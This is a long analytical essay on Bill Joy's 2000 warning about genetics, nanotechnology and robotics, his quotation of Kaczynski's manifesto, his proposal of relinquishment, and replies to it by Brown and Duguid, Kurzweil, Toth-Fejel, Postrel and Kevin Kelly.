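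Joy's second point is that GNR could be accessible to more people than earlier weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to require large-scale activities. He expects GNR to require neither large facilities nor rare materials, so knowledge alone would be enough. He calls the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction and fears it will give "extreme individuals" a power that only states have had.

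He gave a longer list of the differences from nuclear technology in an interview published as Salon's *Killjoy* (2000):

1. Everything happens faster.
2. Self-replication lets one person have a very wide effect.
3. Nobody can call back a deadly organism after releasing it. A nuclear war would destroy cities but not all life.
4. The technologies are commercial rather than military, and enormously valuable.
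5. Anybody with a powerful enough personal computer could use them.
6. They blur the line between machines and living things.
7. Nobody can foresee the outcome in any detail, because so many fields are advancing at once.

The warning depends mostly on the second and fifth items, self-replication and cheap tools. Without self-replication, the harm one attacker can do stays roughly in proportion to the attacker's resources. Only a few laboratories could make something that replicates if the tools were expensive.

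The three technologies do not fit this pattern equally well, though. Natural diseases and some older biological weapons already copied themselves, so the new element in genetics is the number of people who could design a disease. Joy says his major concern about genetic engineering is that it gives people the power to create a White Plague, whether in war, by accident or in a terrorist attack.

In nanotechnology, both the replication and the access were hypothetical. The engineer Eric Drexler had imagined "assemblers" that would build almost anything atom by atom, and warned that artificial bacteria of this sort could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Specialists called this the grey goo problem. Physicists had persuaded Joy that assemblers wouldn't work any time soon, but in 1999 one of them, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that electronics made from single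 molecules was now practical. Joy concluded that assemblers were quite likely within 20 years. Nearly a quarter of a century later they hadn't arrived, and James Pethokoukis's *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* still called them a science-fiction cliché.

Joy made a similar inference about robots. He had expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chips' power, to run out around 2010. Molecular electronics convinced him that it could continue for another 30 years, which would make the computers of 2030 a million times as powerful as those of 2000. (One doubling every 18 months gives 20 doublings in 30 years, or slightly more than a million.) He thought this would be enough for an intelligent robot, and that it was a small step from there to a robot species that makes improved copies of itself. But more computing power doesn't by itself produce intelligence,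 and making a body takes mines and factories. Joy knew the first difficulty well. He says he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, and that software is so fragile that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. He treats this as a reason to expect the future to go badly, but it could equally have been a reason to expect intelligent robots later than 2030.

The danger from robots also differs in kind from the other two, because Moravec's robots displace humanity through ordinary commerce, without any help from an extreme individual. Joy groups all three technologies under one abbreviation and explains their danger the same way, which hides how little the other two have to do with the passage he quoted.

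Joy wavered even on whom to fear. He told Salon in April 2000 that he wasn't worried about the commercial companies and wanted to prevent "crazy people" from getting the technology. In the same year he told Walker that he worried less about a megalomaniac out of a James Bond film than about a normal business venture with a disastrous and unforeseen result. The essay covers both accidents and abuses. But Kaczynski is an example only of abuse, and someone who mainly feared accidents would have little reason to mention him.

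### What the atomic scientists should have taught us

Joy uses the Manhattan Project to show how capable and well-meaning people can build something terrible without quite deciding to. J. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues had been driven by fear that Hitler might get the bomb. After Germany surrendered, some physicists felt the work should perhaps stop. Oppenheimer argued for continuing because the new United Nations ought to know in advance that such weapons existed. Joy finds this reason a bit strange and thinks momentum is a better explanation, since the first test was almost ready.

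The physicists went ahead with that test despite an early worry, based on a calculation by Edward Teller, that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and Teller said he was later able to rule it out entirely. Within a month of the test, American planes bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A plan for international control of atomic energy went to the United Nations in 1946 and failed. The Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both sides had tested hydrogen bombs.

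Joy comes closest here to the idea of autonomous technology. He writes that progress "can take on a life of its own" and quotes Thoreau's remark that we do not ride on the railroad; it rides upon us. He also observes that in each GNR technology, a sequence of small, individually sensible advances adds up to great power and great danger. Kaczynski had similarly argued that each new device looks useful on its own, but Joy doesn't attribute the idea to him and could have got it from many other writers.

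Joy's version is the weaker one, in which habit, money and competition carry people along. He quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said that the bomb fell on Japan because nobody had the courage or foresight to say no. That example requires the weaker version, since it implies that somebody could have said no. Kaczynski's argument depends on technology overpowering every attempt to restrain it, while Joy has to show only that restraint is hard and that people have to start early.

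Joy cites two estimates of how likely disaster is. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at no less than 30 percent, and Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of making it through. Joy finds neither encouraging, and notes that they leave out horrible outcomes short of extinction. But he gives no reason to trust the numbers, and the rest of his argument doesn't use them. It requires only that the risk be too large to accept for the sake of more knowledge and more things.

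### Why he rejects escape and defence

Joy considers two ways to survive the technologies without giving them up. One is to leave Earth using probes that travel from star to star and copy themselves. If Kurzweil and Moravec are right about timing, this might be necessary by the middle of the century. Joy asks who would take responsibility for the people left behind, which would be most of us, and suspects that our problems would follow us anyway. He does not mention that the plan relies on self-replicating machines, the same danger people would be leaving Earth to escape.

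The other way is to build shields. Joy starts with the Reagan administration's Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed defence against Soviet missiles. He cites the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local defences might, at vast expense, let through only a few percent of the missiles, but that a shield for the whole country was nonsense. Clarke suspected that a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but that the work would also produce even worse weapons. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere. Joy replies that it could attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He says only that similar difficulties apply to genetics and robotics.

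He gave Walker a more general reason. An attacker needs only one virus that works, while a defender has to stop every one, including those nobody has seen before. To do that, a society would need a perfect immune system, which is impossible.

Joy's objection shows that a defence can't be perfect, but an imperfect one may still help a great deal. People have survived epidemics with imperfect immune systems and imperfect vaccines, because slowing a disease can be enough to stop it spreading. Whether that would work against an engineered disease depends on how fast it spreads and how fast people respond, and Joy discusses neither. His objection also applies to the remedy he prefers, because if one person with the right knowledge can destroy everything, a ban on that knowledge has to catch every such person too. The best reply on his behalf is that even an imperfect ban leaves fewer people able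 to do harm, whereas a failed defence may be a new danger.

### Relinquishment

Joy himself proposes relinquishment, which means holding back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He grants that knowledge is good and that open access to it is a bedrock value, but says people have to re-examine even these beliefs if unlimited development puts everyone in danger of extinction.

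His precedent is the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. As he tells it, the government realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but would be easy for others to copy, so the country would be safer without them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 extended the idea to other states. He hopes that abolishing nuclear weapons could help build a habit of relinquishment, though when he wrote, the Senate had just rejected a treaty to ban nuclear tests.

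For GNR he proposes the following:

- inspections of the kind designed for biological weapons, on an unprecedented scale, in cyberspace as well as in laboratories
- new protections for intellectual property, so that companies can open their work to inspectors without losing their secrets
- a code of conduct for scientists and engineers, on the model of the Hippocratic oath, with the courage to expose violations even at high personal cost

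Joy admits most of the difficulties. Verification gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and GNR research doesn't divide into military and commercial parts. Verification was easier in 1945, because inspectors could detect radioactivity and governments could keep weapons research in national laboratories. Companies and individuals would resist the loss of privacy. When Salon asked how to keep dangerous products from the wrong people, he suggested secret patents, but immediately added that these might make things worse and that people accused of infringing one would be in a Kafkaesque situation. The Register said his verification regime didn't seem very practical.

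Joy's precedent is weaker than he suggests. The United States gave up biological weapons but continued biological research, so its decision doesn't show that a country can give up a field of knowledge. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and secretly continued to develop biological weapons for years. The convention has never had its own inspectors, so Joy is asking for a much larger version of an inspection system that governments hadn't managed to create for biological weapons.

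Joy also never says which kinds of knowledge people should give up. He says that ideas, unlike plutonium, can't be taken back once they are out, so relinquishment has to come before discovery. But he also told Salon that nobody can foresee outcomes with any specificity. It is hard to see how a society could forbid a discovery in time if it can't tell beforehand which discoveries will be dangerous. It might forbid whole fields, but then it would also lose the cures for disease that Joy hopes for.

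He wasn't confident that any of this would happen. Before publication he told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in such advances in the commercial world. In April he told Salon that action was a very long way off and that people might have to hope for luck. But he didn't give up the idea, and in *How much do we need to know?* Gregory Huang (2006) still summarised his message as a call to limit access to information and technologies that could empower malign individuals. In a later talk, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk*, Joy agreed that technology could help with education, the environment and pandemics, but said that more technology couldn't solve a problem with managing technology.

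### How much of this depends on Kaczynski

Joy's argument would change very little if he had never read the quoted passage. Self-replication, easy access to the technology, the history of the bomb, the objections to shields and the case for relinquishment all come from elsewhere. In 1989, six years before the manifesto appeared, Joy told a nanotechnology conference that scientists couldn't simply do their science and ignore the ethical issues. Moravec is a fuller source even for the prospect of robots replacing people, the part of the argument closest to Kaczynski.

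Kaczynski and Joy worry about opposite distributions of power. In Kaczynski's scenarios, power collects in the machines or in a tiny elite, and ordinary people have none. Joy fears that power will spread until any individual can cause a catastrophe. He told Walker that some problems, such as environmental damage, come from the sum of many reasonable choices, but that GNR adds a direct threat from the behaviour of individuals, which he considered more dire. The drift into dependence that Kaczynski describes is a problem of the first kind, so by Joy's ranking it is the less serious one.

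Kaczynski gives Joy a way into the subject and an example. He is a more apt example than Joy's one-line joke suggests, because he was gifted, worked alone and had a settled wish to kill. The limits of his tools seem to be much of the reason he didn't kill more people. It is less clear whether he would have released a plague, since he mostly chose particular targets, though he accepted the mass deaths that his revolution would bring.

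Joy asks his readers to judge the passage apart from the man who wrote it, and then to keep the man in mind as a warning. The two requests are consistent, because a dangerous person may reason well about danger, but the tension between them helps explain why reporters had trouble saying what Joy had taken from Kaczynski.

### Treaties against revolution

Joy and Kaczynski both think that people should give up some technology, but they agree on little else. Kaczynski wants a revolution against all of industry because of his unified-system claim. Relinquishment requires that claim to be false, since people would give up the dangerous parts of technology and keep the rest. Joy never mentions the claim, but he touches on part of it when he admits that inspectors would struggle to tell dangerous research from useful research. He considers this problem difficult but "not an unsolvable one". Kaczynski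 would answer that rules restraining a useful technology eventually lapse. Joy had less than 30 years of the biological weapons treaty as evidence against that prediction, and the Soviet programme weakens his case.

Joy also wants economic and scientific life to continue in some form. He says that he is not a Luddite and that the Industrial Revolution has improved everyone's life immeasurably. He says he is still working to make software more reliable, although he would have to stop if he came to believe that this made the world more dangerous. But he suggests, drawing on the Dalai Lama and the French writer Jacques Attali, that people replace the pursuit of near immortality with an ideal of fraternity, in which each person's happiness depends on that of others.

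Joy's view of happiness is unexpectedly close to Kaczynski's "power process", the idea that people need goals that take effort. Joy takes from the Greeks the idea that happiness consists in using one's powers in a life that gives them scope, and concludes that people need "meaningful challenges". But he expects people to find such challenges outside perpetual economic growth, while Kaczynski thought industrial society could offer only substitutes.

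The sharpest conflict is over freedom. Joy told Salon that individuals can't be free to use anything so powerful, and that society would have to restrict their actions, the information or the tools. Somebody would have to decide what to restrict, inspect the laboratories and hold the secrets. The few people who did this would have better techniques of control than anyone has now. The second half of the quoted passage warns of such a group. Joy reprinted the warning in full but doesn't say how his inspectors would differ from that group.

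## How readers answered Joy's essay

Critics attacked Joy's forecasts and his proposal for inspectors much more than his decision to quote Kaczynski. Most of the longer replies from 2000 and 2001 mention Kaczynski only in passing or not at all. A few writers argued with the quoted passage, but even they didn't say Joy should have left it out.

Joy's essay drew a very large response, though nobody seems to have measured it properly. Kurzweil told a panel, printed in Partisan Review (2002) as *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, that about ten thousand articles had been written about it, but he didn't say who had counted them or how. About 1,000 people filled a Stanford auditorium to hear Joy debate Moravec and other optimists. Karin (2000), who directed a supercomputing partnership, wrote in July that the essay was "getting a lot of buzz". According to Dixon (2000), in *Our Technological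 Future*, Joy was still giving talks or publishing follow-ups at least once a week in October. Good Morning America compared the essay to Einstein's 1939 letter warning Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Virginia Postrel pointed out in Reason's *Joy, to the World* that the comparison came from Joy himself, and that Einstein hadn't advised Roosevelt to give up the bomb.

Joy told Salon on 10 April that there wasn't much dispute about his analysis. Some people said that nothing could be done, so everyone might as well go faster, and others said that science must seek the truth at all costs. At Stanford, Moravec had argued that people should be proud to bring about a higher form of evolution, even if it wiped them out. Joy replied that humans had not lived by natural selection for a long time. For example, most Western societies had chosen a social safety net, although business would be more efficient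 without one. Three days after the interview appeared, two critics used much the same idea, that societies can choose, against Joy.

### Society as a brake

John Seely Brown was the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid studied technology and society at Berkeley. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused Joy of "tunnel vision". They said he saw no restraints on technology because he was looking only at technology, while the restraints come from governments, courts, markets, professions and protest movements.

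Their main example is nuclear power. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they recall a physicist who promised in 1940 that uranium would heat houses and run cars. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it ended up with only about 100. Accidents, protesters, regulators and rival coal and gas producers had held the industry back. Genetically modified crops looked just as unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumers and governments resisted and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, but faced costs of hundreds of millions after the maize turned up in other grain.

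These examples are good evidence against Kaczynski's claim that restraints on a useful technology always lapse, although Brown and Duguid don't discuss that claim. Kaczynski could reply that coal and gas supplied electricity in place of uranium, so society gave up one source without becoming any less dependent on electricity.

These examples are weaker evidence against Joy. A nuclear plant is expensive and impossible to hide, and a seed company needs customers. Someone making a disease in a private laboratory needs neither permission nor buyers. Brown and Duguid answer that laboratories compete and cooperate so closely that researchers are always watching one another's work. But this protects people only from researchers who belong to such a network, and Kaczynski had left his. In their longer reply, Brown and Duguid mention him only in a footnote on this point, where they say that people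 who cut themselves off can be a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole". That was true of a man with homemade bombs, but Joy's argument was that new technologies would make it false, so Brown and Duguid assume what they needed to show.

Brown and Duguid have a better reply on self-replication. They argue that replicators depend on their surroundings, and that artificial ones would at first work only in carefully controlled conditions, so people could stop them by changing those conditions. Even a natural virus that is too efficient kills its hosts and can no longer spread. Brown and Duguid admit that an accidental or malicious release could still do harm, but they think these limits make the end of humanity much less likely than Joy feared. They also warn that exaggerating threats can lead people to treat civil liberties as a luxury.

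They were also sure that robots were no rivals to people. Computer science, they wrote, was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability, language and common sense of a five-year-old. They cited an MIT conference where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans at zero on a scale of zero to five. Computers now learn, hold conversations and win debates, so this part of the reply is now much less convincing, though the part about institutions doesn't depend on it.

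### How much to give up

Kurzweil thought that sceptics of this kind were badly underrating the technology, and said he often ended up defending Joy against them. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001) he agreed with the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos that relinquishment was wrong, but called him shortsighted for doubting that faster chips would lead to smarter machines. He told the 2002 panel about a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who had said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil had answered that this was a fair estimate at the current rate of progress, but that the rate doubled every ten years, so it would take only 25. (With a smooth doubling it comes to about 30.)

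Kurzweil's disagreement with Joy was about the remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) describes three levels at which people could give up technology. Kaczynski would have them renounce all of it. Joy, as Kurzweil reads him, would have them abandon whole fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil would give up only particular dangerous designs, an approach he calls "fine-grained" relinquishment.

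Kurzweil gives four reasons against abandoning whole fields:

1. Nobody could do it. Nanotechnology is the result of a trend toward smaller parts in every kind of technology, and countless separate projects are pursuing it.
2. It would be cruel. Biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments, and people with cancer were waiting for more.
3. It would be "economic suicide" for any person, company or country that tried it.
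4. It would drive the work underground, where terrorists would have a monopoly on deadly expertise.

The second reason is the strongest, and Joy never says how he would make up for the lost cures. The third shows only that nobody will stop alone, which is a reason for the kind of international agreement Joy wanted. The first and fourth don't fit together well. If nanotechnology depends on countless ordinary industrial projects, an underground group working without them would probably make slow progress. The fourth is more convincing for genetics, because Kurzweil expected that a routine laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb.

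Kurzweil supports his case with Kaczynski's claim that modern technology is a unified system. He introduces it with "One observer wrote", quotes the example of medicine from paragraph 121, and only then adds that the observer is Kaczynski. This time the delay is clearly deliberate, since a page break couldn't explain it. A few paragraphs earlier, Kurzweil had said that Kaczynski's "deplorable tactics" underscored the futility of renouncing technology. So he counts the murders against Kaczynski's proposal, but then asks readers to judge a premise he finds useful without regard to who wrote it.

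Kurzweil also shortens the quotation, replacing the last four words of Kaczynski's claim that industrial society "cannot be reformed in favor of freedom" with an ellipsis. Without those words, the paragraph seems to be about how the benefits and risks of technology are entangled, which is how Kurzweil uses it. Joy had taken a warning from the manifesto, and Kurzweil used a different paragraph of it to argue against Joy's remedy.

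But fine-grained relinquishment, like Joy's version, works only if the unified-system claim is at least partly false. Kurzweil could say that whole fields depend on one another while particular designs don't. For example, medicine may need chemistry without needing a machine that can replicate in the wild. That would be a good answer to Kaczynski, but Kurzweil never draws the distinction and says that Kaczynski is correct.

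Kurzweil's examples of narrow bans come mostly from nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler had founded, proposed that engineers give up building anything that can copy itself in a natural environment. Another rule would ban replicating machines that carry their own instructions. Under the Broadcast Architecture, designed by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine would have to get its instructions from a secure central server, so its operators could stop it from copying itself by withholding them. Kurzweil admits that this is impossible in biology, where every organism carries its own code. His bans therefore work best for nanotechnology, which was furthest away, and offer little protection against engineered diseases, which both he and Joy expected first.

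Somebody would also have to enforce the bans. Postrel had called Joy's plan totalitarian because it would mean watching every garage, basement and mountain hideaway on the planet. She noted that the authorities couldn't even find an alleged abortion-clinic bomber in the hills of North Carolina. A ban on a single design is easier to state than a ban on a whole field, but enforcing it would still require finding hidden workshops. Kurzweil accepts some of this intrusion and lists computer-assisted police surveillance among the protections people will need.

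Kurzweil offers computer viruses as a test case. They copy themselves, they hadn't existed a few decades earlier, and people had feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through. Instead, defences developed alongside them. Kurzweil puts the damage at much less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit people get from computers, but doesn't show how he worked this out. He foresees the objection that computer viruses don't kill anyone, and argues that this supports his case. Because the viruses aren't lethal, he says, more people release them and society responds in a fairly relaxed way. He expects that a lethal replicator would meet a vastly more intense response.

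This example shows that defenders can keep up with a steady stream of small attacks, but Joy was worried about a single very large one. People can restore a computer from a backup after an attack and learn from each failure, but an engineered plague might not leave time for that, however hard everyone worked. Joy had used the same kind of example to make the opposite point, telling Salon that one person had probably brought down the web that February with replicated code.

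### Replies to the quoted passage

Toth-Fejel (2000), an engineer who had written a master's thesis on self-replicating automata, gave the most detailed reply to Kaczynski's paragraphs. *Why the future needs Bill Joy* reprints Joy's essay with his comments between the paragraphs. He says that Kaczynski offers a false choice between machines that rule and people who rule the machines, because anyone who understood intelligence well enough to build it could also make people more intelligent. Kurzweil had said nearly the same in his book. Toth-Fejel also asks why dependence on machines should be inevitable when the Amish choose which ones to live with. The Amish example shows that a small community can refuse a technology, but not that a whole society would, and Kaczynski was writing about whole societies.

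Toth-Fejel's main objection is moral. Kaczynski writes that the masses will be "superfluous" once machines do the work, which reminds Toth-Fejel of the Nazi phrase "useless mouths". Toth-Fejel says that people are valuable because they exist, and that Kaczynski's logic frightened Joy because Joy also measured people by what they accomplish. But Kaczynski was predicting how an elite would regard everyone else, and he plainly hated the prospect.

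Toth-Fejel comes closest of the critics to treating the passage as dangerous. He writes that Kaczynski followed his premises logically "and became the Unabomber", and it scares him that Joy accepts the same premises. This goes too far, because Joy had said only that he saw some merit in the reasoning, and nothing in the three paragraphs implies that anyone should be killed. Even so, Toth-Fejel wanted people to confront the passage and reject it "for good reason", and he tried to do so himself.

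In *Bill Joy's Fears*, a page on a personal website, Kilty (2000) answers Kaczynski's sentences as if they were Joy's own premises. He finds it hard to believe in an all-powerful elite, because politicians will insist on belonging to it and they get their power from voters. This objection is useful because Kaczynski had left voters out, but it assumes that elections would still matter once voters' work was no longer needed. Kilty also says that the economy of 2000 needed every worker it could find, and that perhaps "some guy living in a Montana cabin" had dreamt up the idea of useless masses. The labour shortage is no better an answer to Kaczynski than Kurzweil's employment figures were.

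James Woudhuysen wrote *Tidings of Joy (NOT)* (2000) for designers and manufacturers. He mocks Joy for dropping the names of famous friends, then says it is "more remarkable" that Joy opens with a long quotation from the Unabomber. He reports Joy's disgust at the murders, but also says that Joy agrees with Kaczynski about the drift into dependence, which is more than Joy had said. His main complaint is that Joy writes as if technology produced more technology without anyone deciding anything.

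Woudhuysen answers the drift argument by saying that people have depended more and more on machines since ancient times, "and a good thing too". That is true of looms and pumps, but Kaczynski was worried about machines that take over decisions. Woudhuysen is more persuasive when he says Joy forgets how much labour and investment it takes to turn a scientific idea into a product. The current round of chip factories alone would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and each round tended to cost more than the last. This is a good reason to doubt Joy's timetable for robots, but a weaker objection to his warning about engineered disease, which copies itself without a factory.

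In July 2001, *A.I. and the Future*, a column on the technology news site Slashdot, quoted the passage on the drift into dependence directly from Kaczynski, without Joy. It called him a "demented creature" but added that "he sure has a point". One reader illustrated the point better than Kaczynski had. Aircraft already navigated most of their route by computer, the reader wrote, and once they could also avoid one another and land themselves, the pilot would be an emergency backup who probably couldn't do much. Nobody would have planned this, and no machine would need anything like human intelligence. The example is also a fair reply to Brown and Duguid, who looked for the danger in machines that resemble people.

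### The essay's later reputation

When Joy left Sun in 2003, WBUR's *The Future of Technology* called his article "ground-breaking". Later writers have mostly judged it by its forecasts, as James Pethokoukis did when he noted that the assemblers Joy predicted had not appeared. After a television drama about the Unabomber came out, Woudhuysen added an introduction to his own piece, complaining that Joy's views had become "completely mainstream". He also called Joy's quotation from the manifesto a "friendly reference to the Unabomber", which is harsher than anything he had said about it in 2000.

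Joy seems never to have returned to the quotation. He restated his warning to Salon and to Walker without mentioning Kaczynski. Huang reported that by 2006 Joy's venture-capital firm had announced a $200 million initiative to prepare for pandemics and biological attacks. In 2000 Joy had dismissed defences because they would have to be perfect, so the initiative was closer to Kurzweil's remedy than to his own.

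Kaczynski's publisher used Joy's concession as an endorsement. A note at the front of *Technological Slavery* quotes it and says that "technophiles" like Kurzweil and Joy had expressed their regard for Kaczynski's writing. The note omits Joy's sentence calling Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, which comes just before the one calling him a Luddite, and has no ellipsis to mark the gap.

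## Kevin Kelly's partial agreement and Kaczynski's reply to the technologists

Joy had conceded some merit in three paragraphs of the manifesto. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, which had printed Joy's essay, agreed with much more of it. In February 2009 he published *The Unabomber Was Right* on his blog, The Technium. Kelly (2010) reworked it as a chapter with the same title in *What Technology Wants*. Unlike Kurzweil, he names Kaczynski before quoting him and calls him a convicted bomber in the same sentence. The title still caused trouble when the blog Boing Boing linked to the essay. Many commenters hadn't read as far as Kelly's statement that the bombing was wrong, so Boing Boing had to add it.

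Kelly had tried a simple life himself. He dropped out of college, wandered through remote parts of Asia for most of a decade, and then built a house in upstate New York from oaks he helped cut down. Online communities changed his mind about technology in the 1980s, though in 2010 he still had no smartphone, laptop or television.

### The technium

Kelly uses "technium" to mean all technologies as one self-reinforcing system. It covers art, law and social institutions as well as machines, so he counts the patent system as well as the technologies people patent. Technologies depend on one another and help people invent more of them, and Kelly thinks these feedback loops have become so dense that the system has gained some independence from its makers.

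He also says the technium wants things, by which he means tendencies rather than conscious wishes. In a launch-day talk that Kelly and Myers (2010) published under the book's title, he compares these wants to a plant leaning towards light. The book gives the example of PR2, a robot that looks for a power socket when its battery runs low and goes around anybody who stands in its way.

Kelly counts a system as having some autonomy if it can do any one of five things: repair, defend, maintain or improve itself, or control its own goals. He admits that no technical system does all five. Drones steer themselves but don't repair themselves, and computer viruses copy themselves but don't improve. The standard is so low that a self-cleaning oven meets it by disposing of its own waste, which Kelly lists as part of self-maintenance, so a system can meet it and still be easy to control. He would reply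 that autonomy comes in degrees, but he needs a lot of it to support his suggestion that the human mind may be the weakest influence on the technium.

Kaczynski wrote that the system has needs but didn't properly explain how something mindless could have any. Kelly makes a better attempt at an explanation, using feedback loops. His clearest example is the car. As cars succeed, they draw money away from public transport, which gets worse, so more people buy cars. But each step in that loop is a decision by a driver, a voter or a transport authority. The example therefore supports the weaker form of autonomous technology, in which nobody is in control, but doesn't show that the system has an agenda.

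### Kelly's eight steps

In the essay, Kelly reduces the manifesto to eight steps. He doesn't go through them one at a time, but the essay and the chapter make his opinion of each fairly clear.

| Kaczynski's argument, as Kelly states it | Kelly's view |
|---|---|
| 1. Society limits personal freedom, as it must. | Accepts |
| 2. The stronger technology makes society, the less freedom people have. | Rejects; this is his main objection |
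| 3. Technology destroys nature, which strengthens technology further. | Accepts that the damage is real, but thinks greener technologies can replace harmful ones |
| 4. This self-amplification is stronger than politics. | Mostly accepts |
| 5. Using technology or politics to tame the system only strengthens it. | Agrees that the remedy is more technology, but welcomes it |
| 6. People must therefore destroy technological civilisation, because they can't reform it. | Rejects |
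| 7. Neither technology nor politics can destroy it, so people must push it towards its own collapse. | Rejects, because collapse would kill billions |
| 8. They must then finish it off before it recovers. | Rejects |

Kelly also endorses the unified-system claim. He reprints much of the passage on the drift into dependence, without the part about the elite, and finds it "hard to argue against". He says that autopilots already fly complex aircraft and algorithms run the electrical grid. Turning off the internet would be difficult even if most people wanted to, because its designers built it to keep going.

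Kelly's quotations are less careful than Kurzweil's. Right after the passage on drift, he adds a prediction from paragraph 157, that technology will eventually acquire near-complete control over human behaviour. Kaczynski wrote that this was likely if industrial society survived, but Kelly leaves out both the condition and the "likely".

The eight steps also leave out the power process, which is Kaczynski's reason for thinking that a comfortable life in industrial society is a bad one. The 2009 essay includes the term in a quotation about the boredom and depression that follow when people lack "adequate opportunity" to go through the process. In the book, Kelly replaces the term with an ellipsis, so readers never learn what the opportunity was for. He presents the whole quotation as expressing Kaczynski's frustration at failing to fit into professional life, but its last sentence, a list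 of "feelings of inferiority", comes from paragraph 10, where Kaczynski is describing leftists.

The step about nature is largely Kelly's own addition. Kaczynski explains in paragraph 5 that he has written very little about environmental damage because other movements already deal with it.

### Why he quoted a murderer

Some of Kelly's friends advised him to leave the Unabomber out of the book, and some were deeply upset when he didn't. He says he was dismayed that a mentally ill murderer had written one of the most astute analyses of the technium. He gives three reasons for quoting it at length:

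1. It makes the case for the technium's autonomy succinctly, and often better than he can.
2. He hasn't found a better example of the view that the world's greatest problems come from the whole system of technology and not from individual inventions.
3. It shows that people who hate technology, as well as people who like it, recognise its growing autonomy.

The first reason is hard to accept, because a page earlier Kelly quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner making much the same case. In *A Severe Maverick Complex* (The New Republic, 2011), the critic Evgeny Morozov found it comical that Kelly had treated the Unabomber as the sharpest critic of technology. Morozov pointed out that Winner had documented the long history of the idea in 1977, and that Kelly neglected Ellul and the German philosophers who had developed it. Joseph Reagle's review was otherwise fairly friendly, but he also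 complained that Kelly hardly engaged with decades of earlier debate.

This neglect also weakens the third reason. Agreement between a friend and an enemy of technology is some evidence for their conclusion if they reached it separately, but Kaczynski had read Ellul, and Kelly draws heavily on Winner, whose book is largely about Ellul.

The second reason is stronger, since few critics want to abolish industry altogether. But Kaczynski is also a convenient opponent, much easier to answer than a critic who wanted to keep antibiotics and restrain the car industry. Kelly concludes that civilisation is in almost every way better than the Unabomber's shack, and Morozov asked how many people believe otherwise.

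Kelly says more about Kaczynski's life than Kurzweil or Joy does, and he sympathises with part of it. He retells Kaczynski's story of walking to a favourite plateau in 1983, finding a road through it, and deciding to get back at the system. Kelly doesn't mention that by then Kaczynski had been planting and mailing bombs for five years.

### What migration shows

Kelly's main objection is that technology gives people more freedom than it takes away. He measures freedom by the number of options a person has, which he distinguishes from latitude, the leeway within each option. Kaczynski had great latitude in his cabin but few options. Kelly says he could hoe the potatoes at any hour of the day. Kelly himself has more options, since he can hike among coyotes most afternoons, hear a mathematician lecture one day, and be lost in Death Valley the next.

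Kelly thinks billions of people have made the same comparison. A smart child in a smoky hut in Laos, Cameroon or Bolivia will struggle against the odds to reach a city. Such migrants go even though they know they are giving up family support, a close community and clean air.

The disagreement depends largely on how freedom is defined. Kaczynski meant control over life-and-death matters, which more leisure options don't increase. Kelly says that Kaczynski confused latitude with freedom, but he offers little argument for measuring freedom by the number of options instead. Kelly also writes that Kaczynski's prison cell is a "four-star upgrade" on the cabin, with heat, plumbing and a better library. He is comparing only material standards, but the example supports Kaczynski's view that people can be comfortable and well supplied without being free.

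Migration is still good evidence that people who know rural poverty at first hand expect to be better off elsewhere, but weaker evidence that they expect to be freer. Kelly himself says they are under no spell but poverty's, and someone who moves for wages or a clinic may not be thinking about freedom. Migrants are also choosing between the village and the city as both are now. If roads, imports and the departure of the young have already made village life harder, moving may be sensible for each person even though the earlier village would have suited many of them better.

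Kelly partly agrees with Kaczynski, accepting that technologies which begin as optional can become less so. Governments now require sewage treatment and some vaccinations, and the spread of cars makes it harder to live without one. He says this web of technologies would be "a type of noose" if the total gains in freedom didn't exceed the losses. In 2009 he argued that people's continued embrace of technology was further proof that they had weighed the gains against the losses and found themselves better off. This argument is circular, because continued use is proof of a benefit only if people could have refused without undue hardship, and Kelly grants that refusing gets harder.

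The book omits that sentence and argues by elimination. Kelly asks why people keep grabbing technology if it is so bad. They might be addicted, corporations might have duped them, or technology itself might have cast a spell on them. But Kelly has consulted for many chief executives and found them as taken in as anyone else. He adds that a spell working through the media should have the least effect on people with little access to media, yet they are often the keenest to get new things. The one remaining theory, he says, is that people weigh the costs and benefits, mostly unconsciously, and find the benefits slightly greater.

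These are fair replies to the idea of brainwashing, but they miss Kaczynski's point that individually useful devices can add up to a loss of freedom without anyone being fooled. The economist Robin Hanson made this objection in *What Tech Wants*, on Overcoming Bias. If everyone in an auditorium stands to see the stage better, they can all end up worse off than if they had stayed seated. Hanson thought that other gains had outweighed such harms so far, but people's separate choices can't establish that judgement about the total.

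Hanson also thought most of the gains came from rising wealth per person, which better technology has consistently produced only in the last few hundred years. Early farming seems to have left people poorer, because the population grew as fast as the food supply. If Hanson is right, today's migration is evidence about an unusual period and not about technology in general.

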